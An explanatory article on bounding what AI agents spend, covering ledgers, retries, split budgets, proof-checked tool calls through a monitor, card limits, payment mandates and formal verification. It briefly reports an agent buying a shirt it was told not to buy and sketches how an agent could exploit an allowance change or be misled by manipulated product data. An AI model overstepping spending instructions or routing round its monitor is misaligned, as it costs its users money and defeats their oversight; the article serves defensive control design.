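With $430 spent and the outcome of one $60 refund unknown, $10 is available. If the shop stops trying to learn the outcome, the $60 moves from "unknown" to "forfeited" and never becomes available again. A receipt that arrives later goes into the records but doesn't change this.

Zhu and Wang prove, under stated assumptions, that real charges stay within the budget through crashes, lost messages and late payments. They checked small cases in TLA+ and tested a two-process database version with deliberate crashes. When they altered the protocol to release money after a timeout, the checks detected the error.

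### Retrying without paying twice

Ana is still waiting, so the shop wants to send the refund again. It can do so safely if the payment company accepts an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the company recognize a repeated request. The program creates the key before the first attempt, saves it with the reservation and sends it with every attempt. The company pays the first request it accepts with that key and saves the result. If the key arrives again, the company returns the saved result without paying again. Ana gets $60 once, whichever attempt arrived first, and one reservation covers all the attempts.

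To avoid a race, the payment company has to check and record the identifier in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrive together, it could find the identifier unused both times and accept both. It should also refuse a request that reuses an identifier with a different amount or recipient.

If the shop built its refund identifiers from the order number and the amount, a customer due two separate $40 refunds on one order would get only one, because the second request would look like a repeat. If it instead creates a new identifier for each tool call, the agent can cause a double payment by asking again. For example, if the agent sees no confirmation of Ana's $60 refund and makes a second tool call, the payment company would treat that call as a new refund. The per-order ledger stops this duplicate because the first $60 is still reserved and $120 would exceed the $100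 limit, but it would allow a duplicate $40 refund because the total would be only $80.

An identifier also works only with the company that received it. If the program switches to a second payment company after a lost reply, that company has no record of the first attempt and may pay again.

A model provider that doesn't recognise repeated requests may bill for each attempt, so the program has to reserve money for each one. If a software library silently retries a call twice, a call bounded at $0.12 can cost $0.36. Agent libOS makes one reservation per logical call, even though a call may involve several attempts. In one set of Zhang's tests, 189 logical calls took 195 attempts. Zhang therefore warns that the counters measure neither billing nor the exact number of requests.

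Limiting retries saves money but can also end tasks early. In simulations by Sigdel and Baral, agents with no policy made 3.8 times the minimum number of calls, compared with 1.4 times under the strictest policy. The share of tasks that succeeded fell from 36% to 7%, so some of the saving probably came from stopping tasks before they were finished.

### One counter or several shares

A busy shop may run its program on several servers. If each server keeps its own copy of the day's total and the copies synchronise every few seconds, the race returns, with more time in which it can occur. Zhu and Wang describe two servers whose copies both show one unit left. Each server spends it, and both copies then agree on zero, which looks right even though the servers have spent two units.

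The simplest remedy is a central ledger. Every server runs the `UPDATE` statement on the same row, and all $500 is available to whichever server needs it. Each reservation then requires a message to the central database, and a server that can't reach the database has to stop issuing refunds. The delay is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to answer, so a shop like this one has little reason to use anything more complicated unless refunds must continue during network failures.

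The alternative comes from database research. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes a way for many users to change the same quantity, such as warehouse stock, without locking one another out during long transactions. Each transaction sets aside the amount it may need, and the database tracks the lowest and highest values the quantity could end up with. In O'Neil's example, the stock is 100 and one transaction sets aside 50. The database refuses a second transaction that asks for another 50 and requires at least 20 to remain, because nothing would be left if both went ahead. It grants a request for 20 that requires 30 to remain.

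The shop's reservations work the same way. With $430 refunded and $60 reserved for Ana, the amount left will be between $10 and $70, and the program must check Ben's request against the $10.

O'Neil also applied the method across several sites. A company with a deal under way abroad puts the money for that deal in escrow, so it can keep using the rest of its bank account while a telephone line is down. Each remote site saves its escrowed amount to disk before it reports success.

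Later databases used the idea to divide a quantity among servers in advance. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a counter that starts at 40 and must stay at or above 10, so the servers have 30 units to share. A server's current share is

sᵢ = starting share + received from others − given to others − spent.

Each server refuses any request that would take sᵢ below zero. When no transfer is under way, the shares and the spending add up to the budget:

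s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ + total spent = B.

Since no share is negative, total spending can't exceed B. Money in transit between two servers belongs to neither, which only lowers the sum of the shares. A server can spend without contacting the others until its share runs out. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) uses a health system's purchasing budget as its example.

Zhu and Wang show that a budget can't stay available during a network failure without such a division. Suppose a failure separates two servers when $60 remains that neither owns. Neither server has a way to check whether the other has spent the money. If both are free to spend it, they can overspend, so at least one has to refuse requests to spend it.

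### Money stranded in unused shares

Dividing the budget can leave money where nobody needs it. Suppose five servers each start the day with $100:

| Server | Share | Refunded | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| 2 to 5 | $100 each | $30 each | $70 each |

The shop has refunded $200 of its $500. A customer on server 1 asks for a $60 refund, and the server refuses because it has only $20 left, although $300 remains in total. If every server had $59 left, the shop would have $295 but no server could issue a $60 refund. The split budget in Khan's experiment failed this way when no share of 20 units could cover a reservation of 31.

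Server 1 could request $40 from server 2, or a central pool could hand out smaller amounts as servers need them. Smaller amounts leave less money unused on servers that don't need it but require more messages, and neither method works while the network is down. The shop can also avoid dividing some limits. If it sends every request about order 8812 to the same server, that server can enforce the $100 limit alone. Sending all of a session's requests to one server likewise avoids dividing the $2 session limit, so only the daily total has to be shared.

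Replies can also be lost in transfers between servers. Suppose server 2 sends $40 to server 1 and gets no reply. If server 2 takes the money back after a timeout but server 1 did receive it, both servers hold the same $40. Zhu and Wang give each transfer an identifier and one authoritative record, which starts as "pending" and can change once, to either "accepted" or "cancelled".

Sub-agents on different machines need the same care, because a compiler can't track a budget that has left the program. A signed message that lets its holder spend up to $0.50 is easy to copy, and two sub-agents with copies could spend $1.00 in total. Unlike a permission to read a file, which can be copied freely, a budget needs a ledger that assigns each dollar to one owner. Zhu and Wang also consider a reviewing agent that receives work from two sub-agents. If both sub-agents refer to the same $0.50, the reviewer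 must count it only once.

If a server stops responding, its unspent share of the budget may be lost. The central pool could lease shares for an hour and reclaim them when the lease expires, but an unresponsive server may only be slow. If the pool gives server 3's remaining $70 to server 4 while server 3 is still running, both can spend it. Zhu and Wang number each generation of a share, and the gateway in front of the payment company rejects new requests that carry an old number. Refunds that the gateway accepted before the number changed can still complete, so the pool must hold back any money they could use. Khan outlines a similar leasing service for model budgets but doesn't evaluate it.

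## Making the recorded spend match the real account

If every reservation is large enough and the ledger stays correct through concurrency and crashes, the shop has proved only that the spend recorded in its database never exceeds $500. The promise was about the actual dollars, which are in an account at the payment company. The program can't make the two match by reading the account balance before each refund, because the balance leaves out payments still in transit.

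Three conditions connect the number to the money:

1. Every instruction to the payment company carries a limit, and the company honours it.
2. The program records that limit before it sends the instruction.
3. Nobody else spends from the account.

A standing login doesn't meet the first condition. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a customer tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The retailer receives a valid access token that the customer may have approved weeks earlier. It can't honour the instruction not to buy because that instruction stays inside the agent company's system.

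### A proof with every tool call

Ciliberto and colleagues work out in full how the ledger connects to the account, using the example of a travel agent with €2,000 to spend. A program called the *Airlock* sits between the agent and its tools. The agent has to send a proof with each tool call, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may take a long search, but the Airlock can check it quickly.

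A *contract* in their sense has six parts:

- the possible states of the system, which include the ledger and the time
- a constraint C that every state must satisfy while the contract is active, such as "the recorded total is at most B"
- a view, which is the part of the state that the agent may see
- the tools, each with a model of every state that the system could pass through while the tool runs
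- a control routine that only the Airlock can run, which waits, corrects the state or closes the contract between calls
- a test of whether the contract is active

Let D(i, s, s′) mean that a tool with input i, starting in state s, could bring the system to state s′ according to its model. If the agent has the view v, it must prove that

for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s),
some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C.

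The agent may not know the exact state, so the proof has to cover every state consistent with its view. It also has to cover the states during the call as well as the final one. The proof must show that some s′ exists, because if the model allowed no states for a strange input, "every such s′ satisfies C" would be vacuously true and the call would pass. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.

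For a budget B, the proof only has to show that b + q ≤ B, where b is the ledger's total and the agent wants to pay at most q. With a budget of €2,000, the travel agent can book a first hotel night at €900 and still book two more at €500 each. A fixed limit of €600 per night would also keep the trip within budget, but it would have refused the first booking. The agent needs to see b. If the view hid it, the agent would have to prove the inequality for every b up to B, which is possible only for q = 0.

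A monitor that keeps a running total would make the same decisions about the hotel budget without needing anything from the agent. The agent's proofs become useful for constraints that no program can decide in general. For a plain spending limit like the shop's, the paper's argument about the account is more valuable than the proofs.

### What the theorem says and what it assumes

The first main theorem is that C holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The proof is an induction like the one for the budget machine, with tool calls and runs of the control routine as its steps.

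That is still a result about records. To reach the account, Ciliberto and colleagues write ρ(w, s) if the record s correctly describes the real situation w. A second theorem then says that the real situation is safe at every instant, provided that the records go on describing it correctly and that every situation which fits a compliant record is safe. They provide Lean proofs, and their final version of the theorem holds for every agent, including a malicious one. It has seven assumptions:

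| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only correct proofs | The proof checker has a bug |
| Each tool's model includes every state that the tool can reach | The model leaves out a change that a failed payment makes to the ledger |
| The contract starts in a compliant state, and the control routine keeps it compliant | The control routine waits while a running charge passes the limit |
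| The Airlock runs exactly the call that it checked, at most once | The amount changes after the check |
| The records correctly describe the account at the start and throughout | Another program makes a payment that the ledger doesn't contain |
| The constraint is strong enough for the promise | The constraint limits purchases, but the promise covers fees too |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own copy of the payment key |

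None of the assumptions are about the agent's intentions, so the shop could switch to another model without repeating the argument. The fifth assumption is the hardest for the shop to establish alone because it also depends on the payment company.

The paper contains worked examples but no experiments. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest measuring whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find their proofs in time, and whether the system does enough useful work for its cost. The theorem can't show whether agents will find proofs in time, because an Airlock is safe even if its agent never finds one.

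### From the ledger to the charges

Suppose the shop also gives its agent $200 for spare parts. The agent pays with virtual cards, each of which works for one supplier up to a set limit. For each card j, let

- rⱼ be the limit that the ledger records,
- uⱼ be the limit that the card company has issued, and
- aⱼ be the total that the supplier has charged so far.

Each is zero until the corresponding event happens. If the agent orders a kettle lid for $45 with a $50 card, the amounts change as follows:

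| Event | rⱼ | uⱼ | aⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The program records the limit | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| The card company issues the card | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| The supplier charges the card | $50 | $50 | $45 |

In every row,

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ.

Adding up all the cards gives

total charges ≤ total of issued limits ≤ recorded total ≤ B.

The order of the second and third rows is essential. If the program requested the card first, the supplier could charge it while the ledger still showed $0.

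Ciliberto and colleagues derive the inequality from two conditions. The first is that only the Airlock's routines request cards, and that they record each card before requesting it and never remove or lower an entry. Issued limits stay fixed, so uⱼ ≤ rⱼ remains true once it holds. The second is that the card company keeps the charges on each card within its limit, fees included, and accepts no charge without a card, which gives aⱼ ≤ uⱼ. The shop can prove the first condition about its own code, but for the second it must rely on the company's assurances and its own tests.

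Because entries never shrink, the $5 left on the lid's card stays reserved permanently. The ledger described earlier would settle the purchase at $45 and free the $5. That is safe here only after the card company confirms it has closed the card, because until then the supplier could still charge the $5.

If the ledger starts at zero, the real account must too. An empty ledger is correct for a new account, but not for one with last month's cards still open.

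Some providers let the final charge exceed a card's limit, for instance to cover shipping. The ledger must then record the limit plus the permitted overrun. If the budget is $200 and the permitted overrun is 15%, four $50 cards appear to fit the budget exactly but could cost $230. If the program records each card at $57.50, three cards use $172.50 of the budget, and a fourth can have a limit of at most $23.91. The program needs the provider's maximum overrun for this calculation, because knowing that overruns are "usually small" doesn't bound the total.

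### Why only one component may hold the key

Keeping credentials from the agent is one way to force its actions through the monitor. For the ledger to match the real account, the shop must also keep the key from everyone else, including its own honest programs.

In the earlier example, a script broke the $500 daily limit by paying out $60 without going through the monitor. A second program with the same key would also break the limit here, because the ledger would no longer match the account and the theorem's fifth assumption would fail.

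Adding the second program's payments to the tool models wouldn't fix this if that program can pay any amount at any moment. Every model would then include states above $500, so the agent couldn't prove that any call is safe, and the Airlock would refuse them all. Those refusals also wouldn't stop the second program from spending. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore restrict who can issue payments instead of trying to describe everything that others might do.

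Separate accounts would be simpler, but if two programs have to share one, it is enough to limit what one of them can withdraw. If the bank limits the accountant's software to $100 a day, the shop can set its own budget at $400 a day, and together they will spend at most $500. Comparing the bank statement with the ledger every night would also reveal an unrecorded payment, but only after the money has gone.

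The same addition works for two payment companies that share one budget. If each company's charges stay within its own recorded total, and the two totals add up to at most B, then the combined charges are also at most B.

### Charges that repeat, run on or arrive late

An agent with a total budget of $200 might subscribe to a supplier's catalogue for $20 a month. If its card has a total limit of $20, the first renewal fails and the subscription can't exceed the budget. If the card allows $20 every month indefinitely, no finite reservation covers the charges. If the card allows twelve payments, the program must reserve $240, which exceeds the budget, so it refuses the subscription. A monthly budget is easier to handle because the program can reserve $20 at the start of each month until the card company confirms that it will accept no more renewals. A cancellation email from the supplier isn't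 enough, since the supplier could charge the card again.

**A server that bills until someone stops it.** Ciliberto and colleagues work through this case for an agent that runs jobs on rented computers. Let b be the bill so far, r the highest rate at which it can rise, and h the longest time that a shutdown can take. The contract requires

b + r·h ≤ B,

so there is always enough money left to stop. If the control routine looks only once every p minutes, it may wait for another period only when

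b + r·(p + h) ≤ B.

If a server costs $0.10 a minute, the budget is $20, the routine checks the bill every ten minutes, and shutdown takes up to five minutes, then the routine can wait until the next check as long as the bill is at most $18.50. In the worst case, the bill reaches $19.50 at the next check and $20 when the server stops.

This calculation assumes that the provider's figure for the bill is up to date. If the figure can be an hour old, the actual bill may already be $6 higher, and the routine has to stop once the figure passes $12.50. The program can avoid the delay by calculating the bill itself from the start time and the highest price, as long as it accounts for billing rules such as rounding up to a full hour.

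Two weeks after the lid arrives, the supplier adds a $30 fee to the card. The entry for the card is still in the ledger, and only $5 of its limit remains, so the card company must refuse at least $25 of the fee. This protection lasts even after the contract has closed and the Airlock has stopped running, provided that nobody can issue new cards. The shop may still owe the supplier $30, because the theorem limits only what suppliers can take through the cards. No card limit applies to a fee that the card company takes directly from the account, so that fee must be subtracted from B in advance, like the model provider's monthly fee.

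A change in the exchange rate can make the real charge differ from the recorded spend. Suppose a supplier in Germany charges a shop €40, and the program records $44 at a rate of $1.10 per euro. If the card company converts the charge only when it settles the payment, and the euro has risen to $1.18, the shop pays $47.20. A card with a limit in dollars avoids the problem, and so does a rate that the card company fixes in advance. Without either, the program can only reserve money at a rate that may turn out to be too low, because nobody guarantees a maximum exchange rate.

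**A refund that returns money.** Suppose the ledger has reached $200, including a $100 card that a supplier has charged in full. The supplier returns $40 for a broken part. If the program frees that $40 and issues a new card for it, the outcome depends on how the card company counts. A company that subtracts returned money from the old card's total would let the supplier charge the $40 again. With both charges, the shop has spent

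$200 − $40 + $40 + $40 = $240.

Leaving old entries alone prevents this, but the agent then can't use the returned $40. If the shop wants to use that money again, the program should first have the old card closed and wait until the returned money is final. The written limit must also state whether it applies to all charges or to charges minus refunds.

### Spending caps at the provider

The provider records every charge on the account, including those from a leaked key or a forgotten script, so its own cap can catch charges that the shop's ledger misses. Whether the cap actually limits spending depends on whether it blocks charges or only sends an alert, and on how old the total is when the provider compares it with the cap.

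Suppose a provider blocks further use once the recorded total reaches the cap, but that total can be D minutes old. If the program can spend at most R dollars a minute, then

overspend ≤ R × D + the cost of calls already under way.

At ten model calls a minute and up to $0.12 a call, the shop can spend $1.20 a minute. If the total is an hour old, the shop could overspend by $72 plus the cost of the calls under way. That might be tolerable for a monthly limit of several thousand dollars, but it makes the cap useless for enforcing a $2 session limit. An account-wide cap also can't separate one customer's session from another's. An alert alone doesn't bound the spend, because calls continue until someone reacts.

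A cap can also apply before the agent can spend anything. According to notes on the website sysdesign-wiki, Stripe Projects started in April 2026 with a default cap of $100 a month for each provider an agent buys services from, so an agent that uses five providers could spend $500 a month. The system that issues payment tokens enforces the cap when it issues them, and the agent can't raise it. The network company Cloudflare adds its own budget alerts.

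The payment company Dakota enforces caps for each payee and for the agent as a whole. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget* describes a request that returns how much the agent has spent, how much is earmarked for scheduled payments and how much remains. The earmarked sums are much like reservations. A program that doesn't check the remaining budget first can schedule a payment that exceeds the cap. Dakota then blocks the payment on its due date, perhaps days later, and the payee goes unpaid.

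A prepaid account is cruder but needs fewer assumptions. If the shop keeps only $500 in it, and the bank allows neither overdrafts nor automatic top-ups, no program can take more than $500, with or without the right key. The shop must bring the balance back up to $500 each morning rather than add another $500. The balance can't enforce the $100 limit per order, so the shop still needs its ledger for that.

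### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches the limit to the payment in a signed document called a *mandate*. A customer who won't be present for the purchase signs an *open* mandate with conditions, such as a price range, a list of shops or a total budget. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a *closed* mandate for that exact purchase. The closed mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the seller's signed checkout, so nobody can use it to pay for a different basket. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the seller and the company that supplies the payment credential to check their mandates in deterministic code, even if the rest of their software uses a language model.

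A closed mandate sets uⱼ in the earlier inequality for one purchase. A total budget is harder to enforce because a signed document doesn't change when someone uses it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires that the new amount plus the amounts of all earlier closed mandates be at most the maximum, and that the new amount be added to the total after approval. Someone therefore has to keep one shared ledger, since two companies with separate totals could each approve the full budget.

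AP2 also forbids a shopping agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection. This rule depends on the agent obeying it, but AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a possible attacker. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) makes the companies that check mandates responsible for preventing reuse. They must reject expired and repeated closed mandates. They may accept several purchases under one open mandate only if its terms permit that and the total stays within the budget. Signatures and expiry dates can't replace the check for reuse, because a copied mandate has both. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes checks at the time of payment to stop such reuse.

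Not every product that checks mandates does this yet. Farigate, a small vendor, records AP2's conditions on budgets and repeated payments as evidence but plans to enforce them only in a later version. Until then, an agent could spend $300 against a customer's signed $200 budget, and the customer would have good evidence of the overspend but no protection against it.

The documentation is also unclear about some numbers, which could lead a program to enforce the wrong limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the price range in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget example gives 1000.00 without saying whether the unit is dollars or cents. If one program writes a $200 budget as 20,000 cents and another reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $20,000. The rule for repeated payments requires the maximum number of payments to be at least the number of "current occurrences".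 A program that counts only earlier payments would allow a thirteenth payment when the maximum is twelve. AP2 does require the payment's currency to match that of the price range, so a program can't compare €60 with $60.

Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight of them as high in at least one kind of deployment. No complete public deployment was available, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Their main conclusion is that a valid signature doesn't show that the customer wanted the purchase, because an attacker can manipulate the product data or messages that the agent reads before it signs. An enforceable budget limits the attacker's gain, but the agent may still spend the whole budget on the wrong things.

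### Allowances in blockchain wallets

On a blockchain, the ledger and the account can be the same record. Under ERC-20, the common standard for tokens on Ethereum, the owner of a wallet can give another party an *allowance*. When that party takes an amount x, the token's program checks that x is within the allowance, moves the tokens and lowers the allowance by x, all in one indivisible step. As long as the owner doesn't change the allowance,

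tokens taken + allowance left = original allowance.

A proof about this program therefore covers the actual tokens and does not rely on a company to honour a limit, but it assumes that the blockchain runs the program correctly.

Changing an allowance can break the limit. Suppose the owner lowers it from $100 to $50. An agent that notices the pending change can take the $100 before it takes effect and the new $50 afterward, for a total of $150. The owner can avoid this by setting the allowance to zero and checking what the agent has taken before setting a new amount. The allowance also doesn't cover transaction fees, which the sender pays in the blockchain's own currency. It is denominated in tokens, whose dollar value may change.

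Other payment systems for agents place the limit elsewhere. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes x402, in which a server answers a request with a price and the agent's software pays and repeats the request. The server sets the price, so the payer's program has to compare it with a budget. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, can instead open a session with money in escrow, from which the agent pays with signed vouchers. If the escrow can't pay out more than it holds, the deposit caps what the agent can spend in the session. Mao and colleagues considered this protocol the most mature of those they compared in early 2026, whereas AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation.

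Developers can check smart contracts with the same tools as other software. IOG's *Automated formal verification for Cardano smart contracts* presents Lean tools for the Cardano blockchain, including a formal model of the transaction, addresses and amounts that a contract receives when it runs. A developer could use this model to try to prove that a wallet's spending rule never releases more than its limit in any transaction. The tools are for contracts in general, so the developer would still have to write the statement about the limit. The proof would also depend on how closely the model matches the real blockchain. IOG's implementation passes all of Cardano's conformance tests except those for newly added types and built-in functions, which are still in progress.

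## From a proof about a model to the program that runs

The proof about the budget machine assumes whole numbers with no upper limit, but a program usually stores an amount in 64 bits. Suppose the shop's Rust code counts in cents and tests `spent + held + r <= b`. The session has a limit of 200, has spent 190, and holds nothing. A conversion error elsewhere turns a reservation of −100 into 2⁶⁴ − 100. The true sum is 2⁶⁴ + 90, but a standard release build keeps only the lowest 64 bits. The program therefore compares 90 with 200 and approves a reservation of about $184 quadrillion. The proof is still correct for the budget machine, but it doesn't cover the shop's program, which uses different arithmetic.

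*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) warns that a proof about a formal model isn't automatically a proof about the program. Developers can connect the model to the program by running the verified code itself, testing the real program against the model, or verifying the program's source. They can also check only the design and accept that the program may not match it.

### Running the verified code

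In Lean, a programmer can prove theorems about a function and also compile it to run. Agenra, the monitor with quotas and labels, uses the same functions in its theorems and in its decisions on live calls, so there is no second version that a programmer could forget to update.

Agenra's two tools for finding forbidden sequences of calls show how much work this saves. One runs the monitor's own Lean functions on made-up tool results. The other translates a restricted part of the monitor into formulas for the solver Z3, so it needs a separate argument that the formulas match the monitor. Shivakumar and colleagues give that argument on paper, but Lean checks only part of it, and no proof covers the translator for every input.

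The Python code around the Lean functions is still unverified. If it dropped the shop's $100 limit while translating the policy, Lean would enforce a policy without that limit. If the agent framework ignored a refusal, the refund would go out anyway. Agenra also doesn't isolate its Python code from other Python in the same process, so an agent that can run its own code needs a separate sandbox.

Shivakumar and colleagues test this outer layer by replaying the same calls through a second monitor written in Python. For the increase in Dyad's free quota, the two monitors agreed with each other and with separately written equations in all 4,272 replays. This is good evidence for that policy, but not for policies that nobody has replayed.

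### Testing production code against a verified model

AWS wrote Cedar's decision procedure twice, once in Lean as the definition of the language and once in Rust for production. The proofs are about the Lean version and show, for example, that Cedar denies by default, that a forbid rule always overrides permit rules, and that a policy that passes the validator causes no type errors when it runs.

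A test program then generates random policies, data and requests, gives them to both versions and reports any difference in their answers. Cedar's developers call the combination of proofs and random tests *verification-guided development*. According to Emina Torlak's 2024 slides on Cedar, failed proof attempts had revealed 6 bugs and random testing 26. The two methods complement each other, because a flaw in the language's design would appear in both versions, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

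The Rust engine answers a typical request in less than 10 microseconds, which matters for a cloud service that makes a decision on every request. The shop's agent waits seconds for each model reply, so the shop could run the Lean version.

The slides on Cedar show a million random inputs. If these are independent and produce no difference, the true rate of differences is below about 3 in a million at 95% confidence, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. In the 64-bit example, 190 of the 2⁶⁴ possible reservations trigger the fault. A million uniformly random reservations would have about a one in 100 billion chance of including any of them, but a single conversion error can produce one. The test program should therefore favour extreme values, such as zero, the limit and the largest number that fits.

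### Verifying the source code

Developers can also prove facts about the source code that they will compile. Dafny is a programming language designed for this. The programmer writes each method's requirements and guarantees next to its code, and Dafny's verifier turns them into formulas for an SMT solver. Here is the reserve operation, without the code that creates a ledger:

```dafny
class Ledger {
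  const B: int
  var spent: int
  var held: int

  ghost predicate Valid()
    reads this
  {
    0 <= spent && 0 <= held && spent + held <= B
  }

  method Reserve(r: int) returns (ok: bool)
    requires Valid() && r >= 0
    modifies this
    ensures Valid() && spent == old(spent)
    ensures ok <==> old(spent + held) + r <= B
    ensures held == old(held) + (if ok then r else 0)
  {
    ok := spent + held + r <= B;
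    if ok { held := held + r; }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the *precondition*. The caller must establish that the ledger satisfies its invariant and that r is not negative. The `ensures` lines are the *postcondition*, which the method must establish. The invariant must still hold, and `spent` must not change. The method must succeed exactly when the reservation fits. On success `held` must rise by r, and otherwise it must stay the same. `old` refers to values before the call.

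Let s and h be the amounts spent and held before a successful reservation, and h′ the amount held afterwards. To check the limit, the verifier looks for values that satisfy

s + h + r ≤ B, h′ = h + r and s + h′ > B.

Replacing h′ with h + r in the last condition gives s + h + r > B, which contradicts the first. No such values exist, so the method keeps the limit for every ledger and every reservation.

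Now suppose the programmer tests only whether any money is left:

```dafny
ok := spent + held < B;
```

The values B = 200, s = 190, h = 0 and r = 12 now pass the test and bring the total to 202 cents. Dafny rejects the method because it can't prove the postcondition. It also rejects the correct code if the programmer deletes `r >= 0`, since a reservation of −50 could make `held` negative.

The solver needs no further help with this method, but it often does with methods that contain loops. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that programmers may have to add assertions and loop invariants to guide the solver, which takes knowledge that most developers lack. Dafny's developers have proposed a tool in which a language model suggests these annotations.

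The compiled program does not include the `requires` line. If ordinary Python code calls the compiled method with r = −50, the method lowers `held` by 50 and reports success. The shop therefore needs an entry method that has no precondition and checks r at run time.

The database is a bigger problem because the shop's real reserve operation is an SQL `UPDATE` statement, which Dafny doesn't verify. To use the Dafny method instead, the program would have to lock the row, load the amounts, call the method and save the result, and all the code around the method would be in the trusted base. The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the ledger while the method runs.

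Dafny's `int` has no upper limit even in the compiled program, so it avoids the overflow. Two similar tools, Verus and Kani, check Rust code that uses 64-bit numbers. Verus works much like Dafny, and it rejects `spent + held + r` unless the programmer proves that the sum fits. The simplest repair is to test `r <= b - spent - held` instead, because the invariant keeps the right-hand side from falling below zero.

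Kani needs fewer annotations. The programmer writes something like a test, but with arbitrary values instead of chosen ones, and Kani checks every combination of 64-bit values. It follows loops only to a fixed depth, so a check of ten reservations doesn't cover an eleventh. To avoid this limit, the programmer can start from an arbitrary valid ledger and check that a single reservation leaves it valid, since induction then covers any number of reservations.

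### From source code to machine instructions

A proof about source code covers the running program only if the compiler translates the source correctly. In *Token Budgets*, Khan acknowledges leaving this step unproved and assigns each property to one layer of the system. The compiler prevents code from copying a budget. At run time, `checked_sub` subtracts each reservation from the remaining budget and fails if the result would be negative, which keeps reservations within the limit.

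Khan's Conjecture 1 is that the compiled program also respects the limit. Even if the source code is correct, the program could in principle break the limit because of a compiler fault, an optimisation, or a fault in Tokio, the library that schedules its concurrent tasks.

The evidence for the conjecture comes from tests. None of 382 sessions with real model calls went over budget, and the compiler rejected all nine short programs that Khan wrote to misuse a budget. Those rejections show only that the compiler catches those mistakes, not that it translates correct code faithfully.

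For a shop, the unproved step is probably a small part of the risk. None of the eight causes of overspending that Khan lists is a compiler fault, and in Khan's experiments, underestimating the cost was enough to exceed the cap.

A verified compiler is one way to close the gap. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof of correctness that is eight times as long as the compiler, but it doesn't compile Rust.

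Another way is to prove facts about the compiled program directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most servers. Such a proof doesn't depend on the compiler, and the method works for any source language. But it needs an accurate formal model of the processor, which is harder to write for x86 than for RISC-V, a simpler open design.

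A researcher at zkSecurity, a security company, does without a compiler by having AI agents write RISC-V instructions and Lean proofs that the instructions are correct. The idea comes from a 2013 paper, but writing such proofs by hand used to take too much work.

### Checking only the design

A TLA+ description can reveal a race before any code exists, as it did for Ana's and Ben's refunds. But its model checker, TLC, never reads the shop's code. Suppose a programmer later splits the `UPDATE` statement into a read and a write to add a log entry between them. The race returns, and TLC still finds no violation because nobody has changed the description.

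Descriptions that language models write can be wrong from the start. Tolmach and Klaus cite the SysMoBench team, which asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude returned roughly the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program.

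An inaccurate description of a program can still help find bugs, because a programmer can check each suspected bug in the real code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. This led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and races. But if such a search finds nothing, the description may have left out the faulty part.

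Developers can narrow the gap by comparing the description with logs. The shop could record the totals before and after every reservation and check that each pair matches a `Reserve` step in the description. This would soon expose the split `UPDATE` statement on a busy day but, like any test, it covers only what has happened so far.

### What remains in the trusted base

Each approach relies on different unproved parts:

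| Approach | What the proof covers | What remains in the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Run the verified code (Agenra) | The functions that decide on live calls | Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime; the Python code around them; the operating system |
| Test against a verified model (Cedar) | The model | Lean's proof checker; the Rust engine on untested inputs; the Rust compiler; the code that builds requests; the operating system |
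| Verify the source (Dafny, Verus, Kani) | The functions under verification | The verifier and its solver; the compiler; unverified callers; the database; the operating system |
| Check the design (TLA+) | The description, for the sizes searched | The model checker; the whole implementation, with its compiler, database and operating system |
| Verify the compiled program | The machine instructions | The proof checker; the formal models of the processor and operating system; the hardware |

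Dafny relies on a solver such as Z3, which is a very large program, while the part of Lean that checks proofs is small enough for other people to reimplement independently. In this respect, a Lean proof deserves more trust than a Dafny proof. For a shop, though, errors are more likely to come from the handwritten code around the verified part than from either tool.

The shop could also combine the approaches, using TLA+ to check how the program recovers from a crash and Dafny to verify the ledger's arithmetic. It could then use random reservations to test the SQL statement against the Dafny method.

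### The falling cost of proof

The standard example of an expensive proof is the one for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code. At that rate, a 300-line refund monitor would take one person about 150 working days, which would cost more than most shops would pay to protect $500 a day.

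Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that language models would change this, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The largest test so far is a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. It started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random data to a software library to try to make it crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned these tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

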